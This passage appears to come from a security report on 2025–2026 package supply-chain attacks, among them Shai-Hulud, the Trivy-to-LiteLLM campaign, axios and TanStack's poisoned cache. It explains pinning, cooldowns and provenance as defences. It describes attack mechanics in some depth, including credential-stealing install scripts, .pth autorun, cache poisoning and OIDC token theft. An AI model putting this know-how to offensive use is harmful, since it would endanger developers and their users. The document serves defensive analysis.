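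Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) sets out the reporting deadlines. Suppose a company sells a desktop program that runs fernchat. At 9 a.m. on a Monday, its analyst sees that an update on its server has the wrong digest, and at 3 p.m. the company concludes that an attacker replaced the update. An early warning is due by 3 p.m. on Tuesday, and a fuller notification by 3 p.m. on Thursday. The final report is due a month after that notification. For an exploited vulnerability, it would be due 14 days after a fix or workaround became available.

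The company files its reports on a website run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The reports go to ENISA and to a national incident response team, which passes them to teams in other countries where the product is available. The site doesn't accept automated reports, so someone has to fill in a form for each event. The company must also inform affected users, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers*.

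Many parts of the AI supply chain fall outside these rules. Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements Are Now* explains that the Act does not treat software used only through a browser as a product in its own right, which would exclude many chatbots. The Act also exempts open-source software that nobody earns money from. Organisations that support open-source projects, which the Act calls stewards, will have limited reporting duties from December 2027.

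The volunteers behind ferntext, the invented Python package, would not have to report an attack on their build pipeline if they earn nothing from the package. A manufacturer that includes ferntext in a paid product would have to report a severe incident in that product, but it might not learn of the attack unless the volunteers chose to announce it.

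## Stolen publishing credentials, September 2025 to March 2026

A package registry accepts a new version of a package from anyone who presents the right password or token. From September 2025 to March 2026, attackers stole these credentials from developers and build pipelines, then used them to publish malicious versions of popular packages.

### The Shai-Hulud worm

Shai-Hulud, which appeared on npm in September 2025, is a worm, meaning malware that copies itself from one victim to the next. Unit 42 (2025), the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, and MITRE ATT&CK's *Shai-Hulud (S9008)* describe how it spread:

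1. A developer or build server installed an infected package, and npm automatically ran the package's installation script.
2. The script searched the machine for passwords and tokens, including npm tokens. To find them it used TruffleHog, a legitimate program that companies run to look for secrets left in their own files.
3. It created a public GitHub repository named "Shai-Hulud" in the victim's account and uploaded the stolen secrets there, where anyone could read them.
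4. If it had found an npm token, it logged in to npm as the developer, added itself to the developer's other packages and published new versions of them.

GitHub, which runs npm, says in *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) that it removed more than 500 infected packages and blocked uploads containing known traces of the malware. A modified version still spread in November. It ran before npm installed the package instead of afterwards, which Unit 42 says exposed many more machines. It could also delete every file in the home folder that the victim had permission to change.

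*Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2025) reports that on 24 November the security company Aikido counted 425 infected packages, which together had 132 million downloads a month. The download figure is the packages' usual traffic, and the infected versions had far less time to spread. Chehab's *Root Cause Analysis* reports that the worm hijacked 17 packages belonging to Postman, which makes tools for software developers, and that infected versions were available for about six hours.

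### From Trivy to LiteLLM

The March 2026 attacks began with Trivy, an open-source program from Aqua Security that scans software for known vulnerabilities. In late February, attackers exploited a mistake in Trivy's GitHub pipeline settings to steal a token with broad permissions. Trivy's developers disclosed the break-in on 1 March and replaced their credentials, but Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) acknowledges that some of the old credentials still worked.

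The developers took a few days to replace the credentials and did not revoke all the old ones at once, according to GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026). Suppose token A can read a project's stored secrets, including password B. If the team changes B on Monday but leaves A working until Wednesday, a thief can use A on Tuesday to read the new B. The advisory says the attackers could have kept their access this way, but does not confirm that they did.

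On 19 March the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy. They also altered two GitHub Actions that developers use to run Trivy in their pipelines. A pipeline usually refers to an action by a version tag, and the attackers redirected 76 of one action's 77 tags and all seven of the other's to malicious code. Three days later they regained access and published two malicious container images.

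The malware carried the label "TeamPCP Cloud stealer", after a known criminal group. Aqua Security says the label could be a false lead, but finds the attribution plausible because the code resembles the group's earlier tools. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) links the attacks in this table to one campaign. The times are in UTC and come from the affected companies and the registries.

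| Date in March 2026 | What the attackers released | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| 19, from 17:43 | Altered tags of trivy-action and setup-trivy | About 12 hours and 4 hours |
| 19, from 18:22 | Trivy 0.69.4 | About 3 hours |
| 22, from 15:43 | Trivy container images 0.69.5 and 0.69.6 | About 10 hours |
| 23, from 02:53 | Two Checkmarx plugins for code editors | About 13 hours |
| 23, from 12:58 | Two Checkmarx GitHub Actions | About 4 hours |
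| 24, from 10:39 | LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 2 hours 32 minutes, according to PyPI |
| 27 | Telnyx 4.87.1 and 4.87.2, a Python package for telephone services | 3 hours 42 minutes |

The altered trivy-action script was 204 lines long. The first half stole credentials, and the second half ran the normal Trivy scan, so users saw the results they expected.

Attackers used credentials stolen through Trivy to compromise Checkmarx, which also makes security tools. Checkmarx (2026) warned customers to replace every credential its altered plugins and actions could have read. Checkmarx had trouble shutting the attackers out too. According to its later timeline, they used cached credentials to publish another set of malicious releases on 22 April.

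LiteLLM is a Python library that lets an application use language models from many companies through one interface. In *Security Townhall Updates*, its chief executive and technology chief, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), say they believe the malicious version of Trivy ran during a routine security scan in their pipeline. The pipeline did not pin Trivy to a specific version, and it kept its PyPI publishing token where every step, including the scan, could read it.

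MITRE recommends vulnerability scanning as a mitigation for T1195, but a scanner is itself third-party software that often runs in environments containing valuable secrets. LiteLLM's developers have since decided to run security scans and publishing in separate environments.

### The two malicious LiteLLM releases

Both releases searched for environment variables, SSH keys, database passwords, and credentials for cloud services and Kubernetes, then encrypted what they found and sent it to the attackers. The stolen data was valuable because a machine that runs LiteLLM often holds keys for several AI companies.

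The releases started their malicious code in different ways. *LiteLLM Hack*, by FutureSearch, the company that first reported the attack, explains that version 1.82.7 ran the code only when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy server, so someone who used only the ordinary library was safe. Version 1.82.8 added a file named litellm_init.pth. Python automatically runs code in .pth files whenever it starts, so the malicious code ran even if the user never loaded LiteLLM.

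A bug in version 1.82.8 revealed the attack. The malicious code started another copy of Python, which ran the same file and started another, until the copies overwhelmed the computer.

Accounts differ on how long the releases were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says about 40 minutes. FutureSearch says 46 minutes and counted 46,996 downloads in that time. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figures are the most credible, since PyPI received the reports and carried out the quarantine. It says the first report came 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, which is later than the quarantine in the other two accounts. A company that checked its logs for only the first 46 minutes could have missed an infection. LiteLLM advises checking every installation up to 16:00 UTC.

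The number of victims is unknown and can't be worked out from download counts. A build server may download the same package many times a day, and many people who downloaded 1.82.7 never loaded the proxy.

### The axios compromise

On 31 March, different attackers published malicious versions of axios, a JavaScript library for sending web requests that is downloaded over 100 million times a week. Google attributes the attack to a North Korean group. Tafani-Dereeper (2026), in *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT*, judges it unrelated to the Trivy campaign.

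*Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) reproduces the lead maintainer's account of the attack. The attackers spent about two weeks deceiving the maintainer. They posed as the founder of a real company, invited the maintainer to a convincing Slack workspace and arranged a video meeting. During the meeting, the maintainer saw a message that something on their computer was out of date. The maintainer installed the supposed update, which gave the attackers remote control of the computer. They used it to obtain the npm credentials, even though the maintainer had two-factor authentication switched on.

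Version 1.14.1 of axios appeared at 00:21 UTC and version 0.30.4 about 40 minutes later. Version 1.14.1 had the same source code as 1.14.0 but listed a new dependency, plain-crypto-js, which axios never used. When npm installed this dependency, its installation script downloaded a remote-control program and then deleted the evidence. Users reported the attack on GitHub, and the attackers used the maintainer's account to delete the reports. Another maintainer alerted npm, which removed both versions after about three hours.

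OpenAI was one of the affected companies. A pipeline it used to sign its macOS applications, including ChatGPT, downloaded and ran axios 1.14.1, according to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026). The pipeline had access to OpenAI's signing certificate, which the attackers could have used to sign malware in OpenAI's name. OpenAI concluded from the order of events that they had probably not obtained the certificate, but replaced it anyway.

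### Why the digests matched

A developer who ran `pip install litellm` at 11:00 UTC on 24 March would have received version 1.82.8, then the newest on PyPI, along with its SHA-256 digest. The file would have matched the digest because PyPI had computed it from what the attackers uploaded.

A digest recorded before the attack would have kept the developer on the old release. A lock file lists the exact version of each package an application uses, preferably with its digest. For LiteLLM 1.82.6, that digest begins 164a3ef3. An installer that follows a lock file with digests does not look for newer versions, and it rejects any download whose digest differs from the one listed.

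Pinning version numbers would have been enough to block these attacks, because all the malicious packages had new version numbers. Pinning digests as well adds protection if someone with a stolen token uploads an extra file to an existing release, which PyPI did not restrict until July 2026. PyPI warns that the common command `pip freeze` records versions but not digests.

Many users had fixed neither. PyPI normally sees about 1,700 LiteLLM installations a minute, which allows a rough estimate:

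```
119,000 malicious downloads / 152 minutes ≈ 780 a minute
780 / 1,700                                ≈ 46%
```

PyPI concludes that 40% to 50% of installations simply took the newest version. This estimate assumes the weekly average held on that Tuesday, so the true share could be somewhat different.

FutureSearch found that 2,054 (88%) of the 2,337 PyPI packages that depend directly on LiteLLM allowed the malicious versions, mostly because they set a minimum version but no maximum. A library's developers can protect their own builds with a lock file, but people who install the library do not get that file, so each application's developers need their own lock file that covers indirect dependencies too.

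### Pinning a GitHub Action

Developers can pin a GitHub Action in much the same way, by its commit hash, as MITRE advises. Pipelines that did this still got the old commit after the attackers moved Trivy's tags. People who requested a Trivy container image by digest were also safe.

Some pipelines that pinned trivy-action to a commit hash still ran malicious code, because versions from before 9 April 2025 fetched a second action, setup-trivy, by tag. The hash fixed the code of trivy-action but not the code the tag pointed to. OpenAI's pipeline may have had a similar weakness, since even a pinned script can install the newest version of axios if it is written to do so. OpenAI blames the use of a floating tag instead of a commit hash, and the lack of a minimum age for new packages.

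Pinning also offers no protection if the pinned commit is itself malicious. To build the malicious Trivy 0.69.4, the attackers changed the release instructions so that a standard step pointed to a specific commit they had written themselves. To a reviewer, the change would have looked like good practice.

The attackers changed every trivy-action tag except 0.35.0. According to GitHub's advisory, a feature that prevents changes to published releases protected that tag. Aqua Security also suggests that the attackers may have avoided it because it already pointed to the code they had started from, and changing it might have attracted attention. GitHub displayed an "Immutable" badge beside the altered tags too, so users could not rely on the badge to identify safe code.

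Old versions eventually need security fixes, so nobody can keep the same pins forever. PyPI recommends a "cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore releases less than, say, three days old. A cooldown of that length would have avoided the malicious versions of LiteLLM, Telnyx and axios, all of which the registries caught within four hours. It works only if researchers or less cautious users find the malware during the wait. A cooldown also delays urgent fixes, so developers need a way to exempt them.

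### How LiteLLM's container images escaped

LiteLLM says that its official container images were unaffected because their build pins its dependencies and does not use the compromised PyPI packages. The second reason matters more, because pinning fixed the versions of other people's libraries, while the malicious package was LiteLLM itself. LiteLLM also found no malicious code in the main branch of its source repository.

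Pinning also would not have stopped the attackers from uploading a malicious image. Dholakia and Jaff say that the same pipeline held publishing credentials for two container registries. The attackers had used stolen Docker Hub credentials against Trivy two days earlier. Such an upload would have endangered users who requested the latest version of LiteLLM's image, but not those who requested it by digest. Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues (2026) report in *Contained* that attackers pushed a malicious release to LiteLLM's container registry in October 2026.

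The evidence that the March images were clean comes mostly from LiteLLM. Its staff computed SHA-256 digests of earlier releases, scanned the releases for traces of the malware and compared their contents with the source code. An outside company, Veria Labs, reviewed the last 20 versions. LiteLLM now signs its images and advises users to fetch the public key from a specific commit, so that an intruder cannot swap the key by changing a tag.

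### What a missing attestation would have shown

The clearest warning was in npm's record for axios 1.14.1. The project's pipeline had published 1.14.0 through trusted publishing, and npm's record linked that release to GitHub. The record for 1.14.1 had no such link and showed that someone had published it directly from the maintainer's account, whose email address had changed. A program that required a link to GitHub could have refused the new version. npm did not require one, and VentureBeat (2026) notes that users have to turn on such checks themselves.

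The other malicious version, 0.30.4, would have been harder to distinguish from a genuine release. The project still published its older 0.x series with a long-lived token, so those releases normally had no trusted-publishing record. A program that compared 0.30.4 with the previous 0.x release would have found nothing unusual. A program that required a record for every release would have rejected 0.30.4, but also the genuine releases in that series.

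LiteLLM had not yet adopted trusted publishing, so a missing record would not have distinguished the malicious releases from earlier ones. FutureSearch argues that trusted publishing would have prevented the attack. It would have removed the stored PyPI token that the attackers stole. But the attackers also had code running inside the pipeline, and they might have published through it if the scan had still shared an environment with the publishing step.

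Trivy 0.69.4 was probably signed, because the attackers started the project's own release pipeline and GitHub's advisory lists a file labelled "0.69.4-signature" among the malicious container files. According to the advisory, users can confirm that an older release is safe by checking its signature and then the time of signing in Sigstore's log. Version 0.69.2 passes because its signature dates from 1 March, before the attack. Checking the signer's identity alone would not be enough, because the suggested command accepts signatures from any pipeline in Aqua Security's GitHub organisation.

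The altered trivy-action tags were easier to expose. The attackers had copied each original commit's author, date and message, but not its GitHub signature. Pipelines that referenced the action by these tags still ran the unsigned code.

### Google's assessment and the count of malicious packages

*Batten Down Your Packages* (Vanderlee and Carrera, July 2026) reports Google's finding that T1195.001 covered most of the far-reaching attacks since the start of 2025. Attacks on finished software, T1195.002, "remain rare", and most of the few known cases were espionage against selected targets. In one, attackers compromised the servers that delivered updates for the text editor Notepad++.

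T1195.002 attacks are rare, but the most serious case Google describes led to the theft of about $1.4 billion in cryptocurrency from one organisation.

The split between the two sub-techniques also depends partly on how analysts label each case. Trivy 0.69.4 was a finished program that reached users through its normal download channels, which fits T1195.002, but Trivy is also a developer tool, which fits T1195.001. MITRE lists the Trivy campaign's attackers, Shai-Hulud and the axios attack under T1195.001. Relabeling a few cases would not overturn Google's conclusion, since the attacks on npm and PyPI packages clearly belong under T1195.001.

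Vanderlee and Carrera support their assessment with figures from OpenSSF, which recorded 1,444% more malicious open-source packages in 2025 than in 2024. The increase is in packages that people found and reported, so better scanning raises it even if attackers are no more active.

The count also gives a package with no users the same weight as one with millions. OSV, a public database that carries OpenSSF's records, has separate entries, *MAL-2025-190886* (2025) and *MAL-2025-190882* (2025), for two packages from the software company PostHog that Shai-Hulud infected on the same day. A worm that infects 400 packages can therefore add 400 records, while two malicious releases of LiteLLM affect only one package. PyPI says that most of the malware it receives comes as new packages, often with names that resemble popular ones. A large rise in such uploads would increase the count sharply even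 if hardly anyone installed them.

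## Malicious packages with valid provenance, May 2026

On 11 May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 npm packages in about six minutes, without stealing a password or a stored token. The packages belong to TanStack, a family of open-source JavaScript libraries for building web applications. The attacker uploaded the malicious versions from inside the project's own release pipeline, and they carried valid signed provenance that named that pipeline. Eight days later a second wave hit more than 300 packages, most of them from AntV, a set of charting libraries that began at Alibaba. Security companies call the campaign Mini Shai-Hulud and attribute it to TeamPCP, the group suspected of the Trivy attack.

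### From a pull request to the registry

Tanner Linsley of TanStack wrote an account of the attack the same day, which traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces. The attacker combined three weaknesses:

1. **Untrusted code.** The attacker copied a TanStack repository to their own account and opened a pull request, a proposal to change the original. GitHub normally holds a newcomer's code until a maintainer approves a test run. TanStack also had a workflow that measured how each proposal would affect the size of its libraries, and this one started without approval. It built the attacker's version of the code, which ran a malicious script.
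2. **A shared cache.** The script put malicious files into a store of downloaded packages. The workflow then saved the store, 1.1 GB in all, to the repository's cache, under the name that the release pipeline would later look for. Two minutes later the attacker changed the pull request so that it showed no altered files, and closed it.
3. **A token from the running build.** Almost eight hours later a maintainer merged an unrelated fix, which started the release pipeline. The pipeline restored the poisoned cache and ran the attacker's files. These searched the memory of the program that runs the build, took the OIDC token that identifies the pipeline, and uploaded packages straight to npm. Another merge started a second run, which published a second malicious version of each package.

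The attacker could predict the cache's name because it contained a hash of the project's public lock file. That hash did not cover the cached packages, so a matching name was no evidence that they were genuine.

TanStack had several safeguards in place, and each stopped applying at a particular step.

| Safeguard | Why it did not stop the attack |
|---|---|
| Approval of newcomers' code | The size-measuring workflow started without it |
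| Read-only permissions for that workflow | GitHub saves caches with a separate credential that these permissions do not limit |
| Code review | Nobody merged the attacker's code, which reached the release through the cache |
| Tests before publishing | The tests failed and the pipeline skipped its publishing step, but the malware uploaded the packages itself |
| Two-factor authentication | It protects maintainers' accounts, and the attacker did not use one |
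| Trusted publishing | npm accepts a token from the registered workflow, whichever part of the workflow sends it |
| Signed provenance | It correctly named TanStack's repository and workflow |

The workflow's author had recognized the danger of running strangers' code and tried to isolate the job that ran it. This failed because all of a repository's workflows can share a cache. Attackers had also used a poisoned cache against Ultralytics in 2024, and those malicious packages had valid attestations too, so CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* is right that this was the first documented case only if the claim is limited to npm.

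An outside researcher reported the attack at about 19:50 UTC, 24 minutes after the last uploads. TanStack had no alerts of its own. It could not withdraw most of the packages, because npm does not let a publisher remove a package that others depend on. The malicious versions stayed available until npm's staff acted. Linsley thinks the project was lucky that the malware broke the tests, since a more careful attacker might have gone unnoticed for hours. Heise's *After cyberattacks* reports that TanStack has since removed the dangerous trigger, switched off its build caches and pinned its actions to commit hashes.

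### What the attestations established

In a published reply to the attack, the SLSA specification's maintainers confirmed that the signatures were valid and the records accurate. The attacker had used the pipeline's real token to get a real certificate from Sigstore. Readers drew the wrong conclusions from the records.

| What was true | What readers wrongly inferred |
|---|---|
| The build ran on a machine that GitHub hosts | Nothing outside the build had influenced it |
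| The run started from the main branch of TanStack's repository | Everything in the package came from that source code |
| The release workflow was running | The workflow's own publishing step had released the package |
| Sigstore had issued a certificate to the pipeline and logged the signature | A maintainer had approved the release |
| The record followed SLSA's format | The build met SLSA Build Level 3 |

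The last mistake appeared in several reports, including Snyk's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits AntV* (2026). According to SLSA, npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2, which does not require builds to be isolated from each other. The poisoned cache broke that isolation. A level describes the build platform, so a user who wants to know the level has to examine the platform as well as check the signature.

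Level 2 provenance still helps against impostors, because someone who registers a lookalike package, as in the PyTorch attack, cannot produce provenance from the genuine project's repository.

SLSA also says that a Level 3 platform would have prevented this attack, which is true almost by definition because Level 3 requires isolated caches. Reaching Level 3 takes work, because a project on GitHub has to run its release through a shared workflow that its developers do not control. SLSA acknowledges that this moves trust to whoever maintains the workflow. Such a workflow would have helped TanStack only if it ignored caches that other runs could write to.

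### Mistral AI, Guardrails AI and OpenAI

Like Shai-Hulud, the malware was a worm that used stolen credentials to infect the victim's other npm packages. NewMaxx (2026), in *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)*, reports that by 12 May the attack had reached at least 169 packages and 373 versions on npm and PyPI, though the counts were still changing.

The victims included two AI companies, Mistral AI and Guardrails AI. The attackers released malicious versions of the npm and Python packages that developers use to call Mistral AI's language models; the malicious Python version was mistralai 2.4.6. They also compromised guardrails-ai, a Python package that checks a language model's inputs and outputs. Like LiteLLM, these packages tend to run on machines that hold keys for AI services.

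OpenAI had installed a compromised package, though it had not published one. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says the malware reached two employees' devices and stole a limited set of credentials from the internal code repositories those employees could open. The repositories contained the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its Windows, macOS, iOS and Android applications. The company found no evidence that anyone had used them to sign malware or had altered its software, and it hired an outside forensics firm to help investigate.

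OpenAI replaced its signing identity in stages:

1. It signed its applications again with new certificates and released new versions.
2. It worked with platform providers to block further notarization under the old certificate. Notarization is Apple's check of an application before release, and macOS by default blocks downloaded applications that lack it.
3. It reviewed everything that had been notarized under the old certificates, looking for software it had not released.
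4. It gave Mac users until 12 June to update, and planned to revoke the old certificate on that date.

Revoking the certificate in May would have blocked new downloads and first launches of genuine OpenAI applications. Waiting carried some risk, but a thief with the old key could not get a fake application notarized, so macOS would have refused to open it for most users. A publisher whose users check only the signature could not have safely waited a month. OpenAI said it would revoke the certificate sooner if it saw misuse.

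OpenAI had already replaced its certificates once, after the axios attack, and Adventures in Nodeland reports that older versions of its Mac apps were due to stop working after 8 May, three days before the TanStack attack. OpenAI had also begun to roll out a setting that makes package managers ignore very new releases. The two devices did not have it yet, and OpenAI says the setting would have prevented the download. The certificates would have been safer on hardware that never releases the key than in the code repositories, although malware on a connected computer might still have used that hardware to produce signatures.

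Another victim, the monitoring software company Grafana Labs, faced a ransom demand. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) says the intruders did not get beyond the company's GitHub environment.

### The AntV wave and its disputed numbers

On 19 May the attackers used a more familiar method. They had gained control of atool, an npm account that maintained 547 packages, and ran a script that published malicious versions of most of them. The second of two bursts released 314 versions in about six seconds.

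The attackers left the "latest" label of most packages on a clean version, but this protected few people. If a project accepted any compatible version of echarts-for-react from 3.0.6 upwards, npm picked the highest, which was the malicious 3.2.7.

Published totals range from 633 to 645 versions, but the detailed lists largely agree. *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again*, by the security company SafeDep, lists 637 versions of 317 packages from the account atool. OpenSourceMalware's *TeamPCP Compromises AntV and 322 Other NPM Packages* lists 639 versions of 318 packages from atool, plus six versions of six packages from a second account, prop. The two extra atool versions are amapcn 0.1.2 and a test release of @antv/g6-lite. They are probably the two versions that OpenSourceMalware dates to the afternoon before the attack, and they may have been ordinary releases. Without them, the total is 643 malicious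 versions of 323 packages. Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits @antv Ecosystem, 639 Compromised npm Package Versions* (2026) and Snyk also count 323 packages.

The reports conflict more seriously on provenance. Microsoft (2026) describes "provenance forgery", Snyk calls the attestations cryptographically valid, and VentureBeat says 633 malicious versions passed Sigstore verification because the attacker had generated certificates from a compromised maintainer account.

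SafeDep examined the code and found that the malware contained a complete program for signing packages through Sigstore, but could use it only inside a build pipeline that had an OIDC token. The attackers published the AntV packages with a stolen npm credential, which Sigstore does not accept in exchange for a certificate. SafeDep, Microsoft and Socket all describe what the malware could do, but none of them shows an attestation on an AntV release. Chainguard's *Mini Shai-Hulud npm Attack* likewise describes the packages as forging attestations when they run in a suitable pipeline. These analyses therefore do not support VentureBeat's claim that all 633 versions passed verification.

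The malware would get genuine signatures from Sigstore in the normal way, but the provenance statement they cover can be forged. The malware writes that statement itself, so it can give a false account of the build. The certificate would still name the pipeline where the malware was running.

The wave also showed that pinning a dependency by commit hash fixes which code a user gets but does not show that the repository's owners approved it. Of the 637 versions on SafeDep's list, 630 had an extra dependency that pointed to an exact commit in AntV's genuine GitHub repository, although AntV had never accepted that commit. GitHub stores a repository and its copies together, so the attackers could put the commit in their own copy and refer to it under AntV's name. They labelled the commit with a real maintainer's name but could not add that person's signature.

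### Revoking a token on an infected machine

The AntV malware installed a program that tested stolen GitHub tokens every 60 seconds for up to 24 hours. SafeDep also found a command that deletes the user's home folder, and the text "IfYouInvalidateThisTokenItWillNukeTheComputerOfTheOwner". SafeDep suggests that the malware may run the command when someone revokes a token, but did not confirm this. NewMaxx is more definite about the TanStack wave, describing a wiper that runs when someone revokes a token.

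Responders usually revoke stolen credentials early, and some of the advice in May followed that practice. Socket told TanStack's users to replace all secrets immediately, according to Heise's *Supply chain attack on TanStack*. TrustedSec's *Shai-Hulud Is Back, and This Time It Ate the Whole Ecosystem* recommended replacing credentials before removing the malware. For AntV, Snyk advised removing the malware first, because the monitoring program might react to a revoked token.

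Snyk's order is better for a developer's own computer. The responder should first disconnect it from the network, so that the monitor cannot detect that a token has stopped working, and save a copy of the disk. The responder should then remove everything the malware installed. Uninstalling the package is not enough, because the malware also added start-up commands to the settings of the code editor VS Code and the coding agent Claude Code. A second background program checked GitHub every hour for new instructions and ran only those signed with the attackers' 4,096-bit RSA key. After removing all of this, the responder can revoke the tokens from a clean machine.

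The delay should last minutes or hours, not days, because the thief can use the tokens in the meantime. If the thief is already publishing malware with a stolen token, it makes sense to revoke that token at once and restore any lost files from a backup. It also makes sense to revoke tokens at once on a temporary build server, which has no personal files to lose.

Registries cannot wait for each owner to clean up, so a victim does not always get to choose the order of the cleanup steps. According to Microsoft, GitHub invalidated 61,274 npm tokens in response to the AntV wave. This probably did not set off the deletion, because the monitor that SafeDep describes watched GitHub tokens.

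### The argument over false assurance

VentureBeat wrote that the attacks had turned npm's last automated sign of trust into "camouflage". Chainguard, which sells packages it builds from source, made the point more carefully. So did the Eclipse Foundation's *Don't become the next Trivy*, which warns that the attestation from a badly secured release workflow "just faithfully records a compromised build".

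In their reply, SLSA's maintainers acknowledge that valid provenance did not protect users from the attack. They describe provenance as evidence about what happened, and say users need a separate policy to decide whether that is good enough. They also say that once an attacker's code is running inside a trusted workflow, no policy on the resulting attestation can fully make up for it.

The two sides agree on the facts but disagree about whether the scheme misleads people. The critics have the stronger argument here. Snyk, a security company, studied the attack closely and still credited the packages with a higher level than they had reached. An ordinary developer who sees that a package has provenance is unlikely to judge it more accurately. But the malware would have worked just as well in unsigned packages, so critics who write as if provenance made the attack possible are wrong.

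Linsley's more specific criticism is aimed at trusted publishing. Once a project has registered a workflow, any code that runs in the workflow can get permission to publish, and nobody reviews the individual release. Linsley proposes either a return to short-lived tokens with manual review or a check that a release came from the expected step of the workflow. Without the review, returning to tokens stored in the pipeline would only restore the risk that trusted publishing removed. The review is the useful part of the proposal because an attacker who had to wait for a maintainer's approval could not have published 84 versions in six minutes.

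### Which policies would have refused the packages

Several strict-sounding rules that a company could set for what it installs would have let the TanStack packages through.

| Rule | Would it have refused the TanStack packages? | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Require a valid attestation | No | Excludes the many packages without one |
| Require the project's usual repository, workflow and branch | No | Users need a reliable record of the usual values |
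| Require evidence that someone reviewed the source code | No, because the malware was not in the source code | Covers only code that someone merges |
| Require a Level 3 build | Yes | Would also have refused TanStack's genuine releases |
| Refuse packages from failed pipeline runs | Yes | Standard tools do not check this, and better malware would not break the tests |
| Compare the package with an independent rebuild | Probably | Many packages do not rebuild identically |
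| Wait several days before installing a new version | Yes | Delays urgent fixes |

SLSA suggested checking for failed runs. Both runs that released malicious packages ended in failure, eight and six seconds after their uploads, so the result would almost always have been available to an installer that looked it up. The check takes little effort and is worth adding, but it would catch only careless attackers.

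An independent rebuild does not use the project's cache, so it would catch more careful attacks, as it could have with Ultralytics. SLSA recommends that users get packages from someone who rebuilds them. This protects users from a compromised pipeline even when the rebuilt package does not exactly match the original, but they then have to trust the rebuilder.

The rule that provenance must name the usual repository and workflow would help against the signing program in the AntV malware. Suppose the malware runs in a bank's build pipeline and uses the bank's token to sign a poisoned charting library. The certificate would name the bank's workflow, so a user who expects AntV's would refuse the package. The rule fails if the malware gets into the library's own pipeline, as it did at TanStack. As with LiteLLM, a missing attestation on the AntV packages would have stood out only if earlier releases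 had one.

A waiting period would have stopped both waves. Socket detected the AntV packages a median of 6.7 minutes after publication, and Chainguard says its default seven-day wait would have kept them from its customers. Both companies sell this kind of protection, but OpenAI, which had no commercial interest here, reached the same conclusion about its own two devices. Waiting can work even if no other users are infected first, because companies such as Socket scan new packages as they appear.

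Microsoft and Snyk also advise developers to stop npm from running installation scripts, which started the malware in both waves. This would not have helped with durabletask, a Python package that attackers compromised on the same day as AntV. JFrog (2026) found that the malicious code in durabletask ran when a program imported the package.

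## New registry rules and attacks through agent instruction files, July to November 2026

In July 2026, three widely used tools changed their default behaviour. PyPI stopped accepting new files for old releases, and npm stopped running installation scripts automatically. GitHub's Dependabot, which proposes updates to a project's dependencies, began waiting three days before proposing a new version.

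### PyPI closes old releases

A Python release can contain several files, such as one wheel for each operating system and Python version. Until July, a project could add files to a release years after publishing it. Suppose the ferntext team published version 1.3.0 in 2024 with a single general-purpose wheel. A thief with the team's upload token could add a wheel made for Python 3.14 on Linux. The pip installer prefers the most specific wheel that suits the machine, so some users who had pinned version 1.3.0 would get the malicious file unless they had also pinned the digest.

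PyPI now rejects new files for any release more than 14 days old. According to PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026), its staff knew of no attack that had added files to an old release, but the only reason they could see was that attackers had not noticed the method. They had discussed a limit since January 2024, but the idea stalled because some projects add wheels for a new Python version to existing releases. After the March attacks on LiteLLM and Telnyx, PyPI checked the top 15,000 packages and found only 56 that had added a wheel for Python 3.14 more than 14 days after a release. Such projects must now issue a new version instead. In the discussion thread *Restricting "open ended" releases on PyPI?*, maintainers complained that the rule broke their trial uploads to PyPI's test site.

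The rule therefore imposes little burden, but it also covers few attacks. It would not have stopped the March attack on LiteLLM, because that attack came in new versions, and a thief can still add a file to a release from last week.

### npm stops running scripts on installation

A package can include a script that npm runs during installation, for example to compile part of the package's code. The axios attackers, the Shai-Hulud worm and both waves of attacks in May used such scripts. GitHub explains that attackers like these scripts because the malware can steal credentials before anyone uses the package.

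Version 12 of npm runs these scripts only if the developer has approved them, as GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced. One command lists the packages that have a script to run, and the developer uses another to approve the ones they trust. npm saves the approvals in the project's package.json file, so the team can share them.

The new version also blocks dependencies that point to a Git repository or a web address, unless the developer allows them. This would have stopped a trick used in the AntV wave, where nearly all the malicious packages had an extra dependency on a GitHub commit. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) gives another reason for the change. A Git dependency could include a settings file that made npm run a different program instead of Git, even if the user had turned scripts off.

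Neither default stops malware that runs only when someone runs the package. On 9 September an attacker published a malicious version of dforge-mcp, an npm package that runs an MCP server (a program that gives AI agents access to tools). Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* reports that the malicious code was one line in a 99 KB file and ran when the server started. The attacker could already push changes to the project's main branch and rewrote the release workflow to publish without anyone's approval. The package had valid provenance, which named the attacker's commit.

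GitHub made two other changes that bear on the TanStack attack. Since June, workflows that run strangers' code have had only read access to the shared cache, which closes the route from a pull request to the release pipeline. Since May, npm projects have been able to turn on staged publishing, which holds each new version until a maintainer approves it with two-factor authentication. This is close to the manual review that Tanner Linsley of TanStack had asked for, but it protects only projects that turn it on. From about January 2027, npm will also stop accepting direct uploads with tokens that skip two-factor authentication, though their holders will still be able to stage releases.

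### Why waiting works

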